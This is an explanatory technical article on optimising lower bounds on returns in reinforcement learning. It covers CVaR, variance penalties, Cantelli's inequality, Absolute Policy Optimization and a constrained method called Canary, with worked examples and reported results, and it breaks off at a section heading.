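# Optimising a lower bound on returns in reinforcement learning: methods, costs and evidence

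## Why the average return can hide bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (the joint angles and speed of a walking robot, say), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. One run from a start state to an end, when the robot falls or time runs out, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

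$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy's return usually varies from one episode to the next. The standard objective is to maximise the mean of this return distribution. This objective is risk-neutral, so a return 10 higher in one episode exactly offsets a return 10 lower in another, and there is no limit on how low the return in any single episode can be.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85 percent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, about one day a week. A second robot cooks a plainer breakfast every day. Both have the same mean return, so reporting only the mean hides a difference that most people eating the breakfasts could notice.

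### Where the spread comes from

Even if the rules of the environment never change, episodes can differ in three ways, all of which appear in the definition of mean return that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from. The start state varies, as when a car arrives at a junction with other cars in different places. The policy may be random, since agents commonly sample their actions to explore. The environment is also random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, depending on whether another driver brakes, for example. *ACReL* (2021) also includes noise in the reward, which is part of the environment's randomness.

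How much of this randomness reaches the return often depends on the policy. If a faulty sensor adds the same noise to every policy's reward, all policies have the same spread and only the mean can be improved. But a robot running at the edge of its balance can fall after a small stumble from which a slower one would recover. Flageat and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot, running each trained policy 256 times and repeating the training with ten random seeds. With noise on the robot's actions, policies from Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that learns from estimates of the mean return, reached a mean return of about 6,752, and their returns typically lay 119 from the median. Evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the policy's parameters and moves towards the perturbations that score well, reached a mean of only 4,349, but with a typical distance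 of 0.87. The researchers had switched off Soft Actor-Critic's own action sampling for the test, so its wider spread did not come from the policy's deliberate randomness. With noise on the robot's observations instead, Soft Actor-Critic had both a wider spread and a lower mean than evolution strategies, at −184 against 4,594, so a wide spread does not always come with a high mean.

People easily confuse this spread with the spread between training runs. Training the same algorithm twice produces two different policies, and the shaded band around a learning curve usually shows that difference. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures the two separately, with one set of measures for consistency across runs and another for the bad outcomes of a single finished policy. The training noise can be large. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) updated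 policies on different small batches of data and recorded the return after each update. For a simulated two-legged walker trained with a standard algorithm, the standard deviation of those returns was about 799. From here on, "return distribution" means the distribution for one fixed policy in one fixed environment. Not knowing the environment's true rules is a separate problem.

### How training raises the mean

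An agent cannot simply differentiate its mean return, because it does not know the environment's rules. Policy-gradient methods get around this. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, set out the derivation. The mean return is a sum over all possible episodes of the episode's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm splits the episode into separate steps. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so they drop out:

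$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The agent collects a batch of episodes and shifts probability towards actions that were followed by high returns. The resulting gradient estimate is very noisy. We can reduce the noise without adding bias by crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it and subtracting the policy's mean return from that state. This gives an estimate of the advantage, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average return from the same state.

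The advantage is the difference between two mean returns, so an update based on it doesn't account for the shape of the return distribution. An action that yields a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 has an expected return of 4, so training will favour it over an action that always yields 3.

There is also the question of how far to move. The data come from the old policy and describe the new one less well the more the two differ. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximise a surrogate objective $L$, which scores the new policy's actions by the old policy's advantages in the states that the old policy visited. They proved that the new policy's mean return $\eta$ satisfies

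$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence (a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their actions) in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. The two sides are equal when the policy does not move. A step that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true mean by at least as much.

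With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty factor $C$ is 39,600, so the formula, taken literally, permits only tiny steps. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm, drops the penalty and maximises $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence under a fixed limit, the trust region. This works well, but the proof covers only the idealised version with exact advantages.

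*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets a similar effect with less computation. PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding improvement once that ratio differs from 1 by more than a set amount, typically 20 percent. Changes that make the surrogate worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, this clipping averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The same objective with no limit on the step averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. Most of the methods in later sections keep PPO's way of updating the policy but change what it maximises.

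### Four measures of a bad outcome

*R2L* (2025) describes risk-sensitive control as replacing the mean with a measure that depends on more of the return distribution. Four quantities are used most often, and they differ in how strictly they cover every sample.

The minimum return is the only one of these measures that covers every episode. For continuous returns, it is the highest number that the return has zero probability of falling below. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls it arguably the most risk-averse measure, because it depends only on the worst outcome. That outcome sets the minimum whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

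Value-at-risk (VaR) is a return threshold that a chosen share of episodes may fall below. At risk level $\alpha$, it is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return distribution, which is the smallest number $z$ such that the return is $z$ or lower with probability at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90 percent of episodes reach the threshold, but VaR doesn't measure how far the others fall below it. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, criticised VaR for this when banks had adopted it almost universally, pointing out that portfolios with the same VaR can have very different losses beyond the threshold.

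Their remedy is now usually called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean return of the worst $\alpha$ share of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u \, du$$

CVaR equals the ordinary mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the minimum return as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. With a hundred episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, its estimate is the average of the ten lowest returns. Because CVaR is an average, single episodes can fall below it. But at least a $1-\alpha$ share of episodes reaches it, because at least that share reaches VaR, and CVaR never exceeds VaR at the same risk level. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) also uses this inequality.

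Variance, the mean squared distance from the mean, stays the same if 100 is added to every return, so it can't by itself set a lower bound on any episode's return. Combining it with the mean gives the mean-minus-variance bound derived in the next section. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners in manufacturing still prefer the mean-variance objective because it has one interpretable parameter and matches the engineer's notion of process variability.

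### Three policies compared

The measures can rank policies differently even in very small examples. Policy A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Policy B always returns 3. Policy C returns 3 or 13 with equal probability.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Variance | 324 | 0 | 25 |
| Minimum | −50 | 3 | 3 |
| VaR at 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −50 | 3 | 3 |
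| CVaR at 0.2 | −20 | 3 | 3 |

C has the highest mean return, followed by A and then B. B and C tie on the minimum return and on CVaR at either level, with A far behind. If only A and B are available, the mean favours A, even though it loses 50 in one episode out of ten, while the minimum and CVaR favour B.

The worst fifth of A's episodes consists of the tenth that return −50 and another tenth that return 10, so A's CVaR at 0.2 is −20. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below VaR. A's VaR at 0.2 is 10, and none of its returns are higher, so the shortcut gives the overall mean of 4. Acerbi and Tasche showed that the shortcut holds for continuous distributions but can fail when returns take discrete values, as they do when every episode ends in plain success or failure. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, A's CVaR is $10 - 6/\alpha$. This exceeds B's CVaR of 3 only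 when $\alpha$ is greater than 6/7, so A scores higher than B only if the objective averages over more than about the worst 86 percent of episodes.

VaR at 0.2 ranks A first of the three, and would still do so if the bad return were −5,000. Robust measures of spread also fail to reflect A's bad return. A's interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles, is zero, and so is its median absolute deviation, the measure used for the robot figures above. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) pairs the interquartile range with CVaR because the range excludes the tails. Similarly, burning the eggs on 15 percent of mornings would barely change the breakfast robot's median absolute deviation.

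C never returns less than B, and half the time it returns 10 more, so no one should prefer B. Yet C has the higher variance, and an objective that subtracts a large enough multiple of variance from the mean will rank B first. Luo and colleagues note that most practical measures of variability lack monotonicity, the property that rules out such reversals. Using semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean, doesn't fix the problem. It is 0 for B but 12.5 for C, because half of C's returns are 3, which is 5 below its mean of 8. The minimum and CVaR never rank B above C, but the minimum ranks them equally, and so does CVaR at risk levels up to 0.5. These include the low levels in the table, where the mean is needed to choose between B and C.

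### What a finite number of episodes can establish

The minimum return would be the natural target if anyone could observe it. If returns have no lower bound, a finite sample cannot provide one, because the next episode may always be worse than all the previous ones. Bounded rewards give a lower bound, but it is useless for comparing policies because it is the same for all of them. For example, if no reward is below −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every policy's returns are at least −100.

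Rare failures cause problems well before that limit. Ten test episodes of policy A contain no failure about 35 percent of the time, and a tester who saw only those ten would mistake A for a policy that always returns 10. More generally, if $n$ episodes pass without a failure, failure rates up to roughly $3/n$ remain compatible with the data at 95 percent confidence. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) report collision rates of 0 percent for their most cautious simulated driving policies, from 100 trials per setting. That result is compatible with a true collision rate close to 3 percent, which would be far too high for real driving.

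Practical methods therefore usually optimise a weaker target than the strict minimum return. This is either a lower bound that holds for all but a stated share of returns, or the average of the worst returns. Some methods do target the strict minimum, but they too have to estimate it from observed episodes.

### When the tail deserves attention, and when it doesn't

Maximising the average return makes sense when stakes are small, repeated and independent, because guarding against a bad return in each episode then usually lowers the total. Suppose an operator runs A for a thousand independent episodes and cares only about the total. A's total averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of about 569, while B's is exactly 3,000. A comes out ahead about 96 percent of the time, and its advantage grows with the number of episodes.

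Each of those conditions can fail. If −50 stands for a wrecked robot, there are no later episodes in which to recover the loss. Stakes may also compound, as in a betting game used by Mead and colleagues. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, winning each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time maximises the mean, leaving the player with 268 tokens on average, but the player ends with none in 74 percent of games. Outcomes are also not independent when a thousand cars running the same policy drive into the same ice storm.

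A defender of the mean can also reply that the reward must be wrong, and that if a failure is really that bad, its penalty should be larger. This works in the example, where A's mean drops below B's once the penalty for a failure is raised from 50 to more than 60. But the choice of numbers matters a great deal, as the driving simulator of Tang and colleagues shows. A collision carried a penalty of 50, and a completed manoeuvre earned more the sooner it ended. Leaving discounting aside, finishing in 25 steps rather than 50 was worth a collision risk of up to about 13 percent. The reward formula implied this trade-off, which a sensible designer would not state openly.

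Tang and colleagues tried raising the penalty, with values such as −1,000, but the resulting policies were so conservative that they often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. They then used CVaR instead. On an unprotected left turn, under the traffic conditions used in training, their policy collided in 15 percent of trials at a risk level of $\alpha = 1$, in 2 percent at 0.6 and in none at 0.3 or below. These results are evidence that adjusting $\alpha$ controls how much risk the policy takes. They are weaker evidence against maximising the mean, because an ordinary mean-maximising algorithm also had no collisions in the same conditions. One failed attempt with a penalty twenty times the original also doesn't show that a smaller increase would have failed.

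A tail objective is a way to specify caution when nobody is confident how large the penalty for a failure should be. Aiming to do well in the worst tenth of episodes may be easier to defend than any particular penalty for a crash. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and the reward still has to rank a crash below a delay. That trade-off seems reasonable in driving and robotics, where one failure can be irreversible, but it is much harder to justify in a video game that is easy to restart.

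### Two different things called a lower bound

TRPO's inequality gives a lower bound on the new policy's mean return or, equivalently, on the improvement in that mean. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) calls it the "TRPO lower bound", and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same result for current language-model training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a "worst-case" guarantee of the same kind, which limits how far one update can lower the mean. PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, so it is even less directly related to what happens in an episode.

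None of these restricts individual returns. Suppose an agent that follows B starts to follow A in a small share $m$ of its episodes. Its mean return rises from 3 to $3 + m$, so the update counts as an improvement, even though its minimum return immediately falls from 3 to −50. A trust region keeps $m$ small in any one update, but later updates can raise it further, and the mean improves each time until the agent always follows A.

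The bound that concerns single episodes has a different form. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, define a lower probability bound as a number $\mathcal{B}$ that the return $R$ reaches or exceeds with probability at least $p$:

$$\Pr(R \ge \mathcal{B}) \ge p$$

For B, the best such number is 3 for every $p$. For A, it is 10 when $p$ is at most 0.9 and −50 when $p$ is higher.

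## Turning the mean and variance of returns into a lower bound

Zhao and colleagues designed an algorithm, Absolute Policy Optimization (APO), to raise a lower probability bound with each update. Finding such a bound directly would require the whole return distribution, which is unknown. APO instead uses the mean return $J$ and the variance $V$ of the returns, which are easier to estimate.

### From an inequality to an objective

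What links these two numbers to a probability is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, which Zhao and colleagues call Selberg's. It applies to every return distribution with a finite mean and variance. For any margin $m > 0$,

$$\Pr(R \le J - m) \le \frac{V}{V + m^2}$$

To prove the inequality, let $Y = J - R$ be an episode's shortfall, which has mean 0 and variance $V$. For any constant $u \ge 0$, if the shortfall is at least $m$, then $(Y+u)^2$ is at least $(m+u)^2$. The mean of $(Y+u)^2$ is $V + u^2$, and the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The probability of a shortfall of $m$ or more is therefore at most $(V+u^2)/(m+u)^2$. Choosing $u = V/m$ minimises this bound and gives the inequality.

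APO sets the margin to $kV$, where $k \ge 0$ is the probability factor. The right-hand side becomes $V/(V + k^2V^2)$, which simplifies to $1/(k^2V+1)$, and so

$$\Pr(R \ge J - kV) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{k^2V + 1}$$

The objective is to maximise $J - kV$. When $k = 0$, this is the mean return, which is the objective of TRPO. Zhao and colleagues describe $k$ as balancing exploration and exploitation, since a small $k$ lets the policy try actions that may go badly, while a very large $k$ can trap it in a poor local optimum.

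### The confidence moves with the variance

A margin of $kV$ is the same as $k\sqrt{V}$ standard deviations, so its size relative to the spread depends on the spread itself. With $k = 7$:

| Variance | Standard deviation | Margin $kV$ | Margin in standard deviations | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 | 99.98% |

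As a policy becomes more consistent, the guarantee attached to its bound gets weaker. This can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always returns 10 and another has a mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At $k = 7$, APO's objective is 10 for the steady policy and 10.13 for the variable one, so the variable one ranks higher. But Cantelli's inequality guarantees a return of only 9.5 for the variable policy with 98 percent probability.

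In the previous section's examples, policy A has a mean of 4 and a variance of 324, so its bound at $k = 7$ is $4 - 7 \times 324 = -2264$, with a guaranteed probability above 99.99 percent. This bound is true but useless, because A never returns less than −50. Policy B always returns 3, so its variance is zero and its bound of 3 is exact, but the formula gives a guaranteed probability of $1 - 1/1 = 0$ even though the return is certain.

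Zhao and colleagues obtain a single confidence level for all policies by putting the smallest variance of any available policy, which they assume is above zero, into the formula. This is valid because a larger variance only raises the guaranteed probability, but it means that the policy with the smallest variance sets the guarantee for all the others. If the smallest variance is 0.0001, the common guarantee at $k = 7$ is about half a percent. The smallest variance is also unknown before training. Their theorem that $J - kV$ never falls from one update to the next is therefore best read as a statement about a score that combines mean and variance. It is a statement about nearly all episodes only when $k^2V$ is large.

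### Using the standard deviation instead

Setting the margin to $c\sqrt{V}$, a fixed number of standard deviations, removes the problem. The variance cancels out of Cantelli's inequality:

$$\Pr(R \ge J - c\sqrt{V}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{c^2 + 1}$$

Now $c = 3$ guarantees 90 percent and $c = 7$ guarantees 98 percent, whatever the spread. A's bound at $c = 7$ is −122, still loose but far more informative than −2264. At $c = 3$ it is $4 - 3 \times 18 = -50$, and a tenth of A's episodes do return −50, the most the inequality allows. A is a worst case for the inequality, so no general formula based only on the mean and variance could guarantee more. For better-behaved returns, the bound is looser than necessary. If returns were normally distributed, about 2.05 standard deviations would be enough for 98 percent, rather than 7.

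The standard deviation also has the same units as the return, and the variance does not. Multiply every reward by a factor $s$, and the mean grows by $s$ while the variance grows by $s^2$:

$$sJ - k s^2 V = s\,(J - ksV)$$

The rescaled objective ranks policies the same way as the original with $ks$ in place of $k$. Dividing rewards by 100 therefore has the same effect on the ranking as changing $k = 7$ to 0.07. Policy C, which returns 3 or 13, scores $8 - 7 \times 25 = -167$ at $k = 7$, far below B's 3. After the division, it scores 6.25 in the original units and ranks first. A value of $k$ means little without the reward scale, and there is no reason to expect a value tuned on one task to suit another.

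Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, listed the standard-deviation form, $J - c\sqrt{V}$, among four objectives that practitioners might want. The derivative of $\sqrt{V}$ is $\nabla V / (2\sqrt{V})$, which can become very large as the variance approaches zero. For a related objective, the mean divided by the standard deviation, Tamar and colleagues had to assume that the variance stays above a positive floor. Away from zero variance, the gradient of $J - c\sqrt{V}$ equals the gradient of $J - kV$ with $k = c/(2\sqrt{V})$, so a gradient method could hold the confidence fixed by recomputing $k$ from the current variance before each update.

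### Variance counts good surprises too

The main objection to using variance, in either form, is that an unexpectedly good episode adds to the penalty just as a bad one does. This is why C can rank below B although it never returns less. It already does so at $k = 1$, where C scores $8 - 25 = -17$ and B scores 3. If C's good return rises from 13 to 23, its mean rises to 13 and its variance to 100, so its score drops to −87. Training on this objective therefore favours giving up the extra reward.

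The standard-deviation form reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. C and B tie at $c = 1$, where the guaranteed confidence is only 50 percent, and B ranks above C at every higher confidence level.

How much the objection matters depends on where the variance comes from. In policy A, failures make up a tenth of the episodes but contribute 90 percent of the variance, so penalising variance mostly penalises failures. The same is plausibly true of a walking robot whose returns cluster near a ceiling except when it falls. This reasoning doesn't apply to a task with rare large successes, such as a game in which most episodes score little and a few reach a bonus level.

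### Earlier variance penalties

Training to reduce variance is also harder than training to raise the mean. The usual planning methods work backwards from the end of an episode and choose the best action in each state regardless of how the agent got there. These methods fail with a variance penalty, because whether a risky action late in the episode widens or narrows the spread of total returns depends on what the agent has already earned. Tamar and colleagues cite a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that maximising the mean under a limit on variance is computationally intractable in general, even when the rules of the environment are known.

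In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row, each worth 1 or −1. Fixed choices give a total of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. A mean of 1 requires choosing at random, which creates variance. The achievable combinations of mean and variance therefore have gaps between the good solutions, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

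Tamar and colleagues accepted local solutions and derived a policy gradient. The gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\Big[R^2 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] - 2J\,\nabla J$$

The last term multiplies two unknown averages. Estimating both from the same episode gives a biased answer, for much the same reason that a variance cannot be estimated from one measurement. Their algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of $J$ and $V$, and updates them faster than the policy so that they can keep up with its changes. They proved that it converges to a local optimum of an objective that, unlike $J - kV$, penalises variance only above a chosen limit.

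Tamar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated investor who could hold a safe asset or lock money into one that paid more but might default. Maximising the mean produced a risky policy with higher gains, and limiting the variance to 20 produced a safer one with lower gains. Maximising the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, produced an investor who almost never bought the risky asset. The researchers took this as a reason to consider other measures. The model was deliberately simple, so the experiment is better evidence that the algorithm works than of which objective an investor should choose.

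### Replacing variance with Gini deviation

The $R^2$ in the gradient causes a practical problem as well. A return of 100 enters it as 10,000, so tasks with large rewards produce wildly varying updates, and shrinking the rewards changes the objective. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, propose a different measure of spread, the Gini deviation. It is half the average distance between the returns of two independent episodes:

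$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|R_1 - R_2|$$

Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value would give the variance. With the absolute value, doubling all rewards doubles $D$, so the objective $J - \lambda D$ ranks policies the same way at any reward scale. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes, sorts them by return and weights each one according to the gaps between the sorted returns.

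This objective also handles unusually high returns better, provided that $\lambda$ is at most 1. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half their distance, so $J - D$ is the expected return of the worse of two episodes, and raising any return never lowers it. At $\lambda = 1$, C scores 5.5, B scores 3 and A scores −1.4, which is the order most people would choose. Above 1, the highest returns start to count against a policy again, and B overtakes C once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. However, $J - \lambda D$ is weak as a probabilistic lower bound. The average shortfall below the mean is never more than $D$, so an episode's return is guaranteed to meet the bound with a probability of at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. Luo and colleagues used values of 1.2 in a maze, 0.6 in a landing task and 1.0 in a pole-balancing task. Their objective expresses a sensible preference between policies, but the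 guaranteed probability that a single episode meets the bound is at most 17 percent.

The maze tests the scale problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell whose reward is −15, −1 or 13, with a mean of −1. A slightly longer, safe route avoids the cell, and its return has no variance. With a goal reward of 20, a direct mean-variance method learned the safe route well. Raising the goal reward to 40 doesn't change the variance of that route, but the direct method then failed to reach the goal. The Gini method learned the safe route in both cases.

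One method penalises the variance of single rewards as a stand-in for the variance of the return. It failed because its penalty on the square of each reward can make reaching a high-reward goal worse than avoiding it. At the start of training, the penalty turned the goal reward of 20 into about −61, which was still better than the total of about −95 for wandering for 100 steps. It turned the goal reward of 40 into about −282, so the best policy was then to stay away from the goal.

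In a simulated moon landing, Luo and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward for landing on the right. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often. On three simulated robots with noisy regions, it earned more than the methods that use the variance of the return and entered those regions less. The single-reward method also learned to avoid the noise on these robots, but it failed in two further tasks where the noise shrank as the robot moved forward.

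These results, averaged over ten training runs each, are good evidence that Gini deviation is easier to optimise than variance. They are weaker evidence about bad outcomes, because the researchers measured variance and Gini deviation rather than the worst returns. The added noise was also symmetric, so in these experiments reducing the spread also improved the lower tail. The method needs between 10 and 50 episodes per batch, which Luo and colleagues name as its main limitation.

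### What moments gain by using every episode

The best argument for using variance despite these objections is that estimates based only on the worst episodes are noisier. At a risk level of 0.02, an estimate of CVaR uses only 20 episodes from a batch of 1,000, while the mean and variance use all of them.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this argument precise for problems that separate reward from cost, such as battery use or time spent in a hazardous area. The aim is to maximise reward while keeping the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds a limit $\ell$ to at most $\varepsilon$. They compare how noisy three estimates of this constraint are relative to their size. This relative variance is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for counting violations, $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR and $1/(fN)$ for the mean and variance, where $N$ is the number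 of episodes, $p$ the probability of a violation and $f$ the share of episodes with any cost. As the permitted risk shrinks, the noise in the first two estimates grows without limit. The third is unaffected if every episode incurs some cost, as with battery use. If only rare accidents incur a cost, $f$ is as small as $p$ and $\varepsilon$, and the advantage disappears.

The result also assumes that extreme episodes don't dominate the variance, and policy A shows why this matters. If a small batch of A's episodes contains no failures, the sample variance is zero and the estimated bound is 10 for any $k$. Using the other nine-tenths of the episodes doesn't help, because they contain no failures either. Cantelli's inequality holds for the true mean and variance, so errors in estimating them carry over to the bound.

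### A cost limit with fixed confidence

The algorithm of Tangri and Calliess, which they call Canary, applies Cantelli's inequality to the upper tail, because high costs are bad. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the cost, its constraint is equivalent to

$$\mu + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}\;\sigma \;\le\; \ell$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean cost plus seven standard deviations must stay within the limit. This is the fixed-confidence form of the bound, and the factor multiplying the standard deviation doesn't depend on the variance or on the units of cost.

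To use the constraint in a policy update, Canary has to express the variance as a sum over time steps. It adds the total cost so far, $y$, to the state that the agent observes. A step with cost $c$ increases the square of this total by $c^2 + 2yc$, and these increases sum to the squared cost of the whole episode. The algorithm can then estimate advantages for the squared cost just as it does for reward. Each update maximises reward inside a trust region, subject to the constraint. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint, Canary ignores reward and reduces the violation, starting with the mean cost if that alone is over the limit.

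Tangri and Calliess tested it with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on a four-legged robot with a battery budget, a robot navigating around hazards and a small grid with icy tiles. For the second half of training, each cell below gives the share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit, the share of 30 training runs in which at most 2 percent of episodes did so, and the average reward.

| Method | Battery robot | Hazard navigation | Icy grid |
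|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| Trust region with CVaR constraint | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| Trust region, counting violations | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO with CVaR penalty | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

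Canary had the fewest violations on every task, and its lead was largest where cost accumulates at every step, as expected from the noise argument. On hazard navigation, the CVaR constraint kept as many runs safe as Canary did and earned a somewhat higher average reward. Every constrained method gave up substantial reward for safety, and Canary usually gave up the most. On the icy grid, it earned about a third less reward than unconstrained PPO, while the CVaR constraint earned 7 percent less.

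Canary was safe partly because Cantelli's inequality is loose. In every run on the two robot tasks, Canary ended without meeting its own constraint, which required mean cost to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. The typical gap was 6.1 standard deviations for the battery robot and 5.0 for hazard navigation. Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6 and 3.8 percent at those gaps, and the actual rates were well below that. Assuming a normal distribution would have caused a much larger error in the other direction. It predicts violation rates of around one in a billion for the battery robot and one in ten million for hazard navigation, which are too low by factors of about two million and thirty thousand.

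Keeping cost separate from reward also makes the objection about good surprises much weaker. An episode with an unusually high reward doesn't tighten Canary's constraint. An episode with an unusually low cost still does if it raises the standard deviation enough, but extra variation carries no penalty while the constraint holds with room to spare. APO uses a single return, so its penalty includes every deviation from the mean, however well the policy performs.

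## How each policy update is made to raise the bound

An APO update has to choose a new policy using only episodes from the current one, so it can't measure the new policy's $J - kV$ in advance. Zhao and colleagues get around this with the argument that Schulman and colleagues used for the mean return. Write $B$ for the true bound $J - kV$. They construct a surrogate $M$ that is never higher than $B$ for any new policy $\pi'$ and equals $B$ at the current policy $\pi$. If $\pi'$ maximises $M$, then

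$$B(\pi') \;\ge\; M(\pi') \;\ge\; M(\pi) \;=\; B(\pi)$$

The middle step holds because the current policy is one of the candidates, so the update cannot lower the bound, though it may leave it unchanged.

The argument requires that $M$ never exceed $B$ and that the two be equal at the current policy. If $M were higher than $B$ somewhere, the update could move to a policy that raises $M$ without raising $B$. If $M$ were 5 below $B$ at the current policy, $M$ could rise by 3 while $B$ fell by as much as 2.

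A lower limit on $J - kV$ requires a lower limit on the mean and an upper limit on the variance. For the mean, APO reuses the inequality from *Constrained Policy Optimization*:

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(s)}\Big]$$

The average runs over states $s$ that the current policy visits and actions $a$ that the new policy takes there. $A$ is the current policy's advantage, $D_{\text{KL}}(s)$ is the KL divergence between the two policies in state $s$, and $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The variance is much harder to work out than the average.

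### Splitting the variance

Returns vary because episodes start in different states and because episodes from the same start turn out differently. The variance is the sum of these two parts:

$$V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\text{Var}(R \mid s_0)\big]}_{\text{mean of the variances}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_{s_0}\big[v(s_0)\big]}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the start state and $v(s)$ is the policy's mean return from state $s$. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state where the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the other half start in a state where it is always 20. The variances of the return from these two states are 25 and 0, which average 12.5. The mean returns are 5 and 20, and the variance of those means is 56.25. The total variance is the sum of 12.5 and 56.25, which is 68.75.

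Both parts depend on how much the update changes the value of each state, $\eta(s) = v'(s) - v(s)$, where $v'$ belongs to the new policy. APO estimates this change by following the current policy from $s$ and adding up, with discounting, the average advantage of the new policy's actions in each state along the way. Call this sum $T(s)$. It is slightly wrong because the new policy would visit other states, but the error has a limit:

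$$|\eta(s)| \;\le\; \bar\eta(s) = |T(s)| + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute size and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state.

The variance of the means is $\mathbb{E}[v'(s_0)^2] - J(\pi')^2$. Since $v'^2 - v^2 = \eta^2 + 2v\eta$, its upper limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_0)^2\big] + \max_s\big(\bar\eta(s)^2 + 2|v(s)|\,\bar\eta(s)\big) - J_{\min}^2$$

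where $J_{\min}^2$ is the smallest square that the new mean could have, given the lower limit above and a matching upper limit.

### Following the variance through an episode

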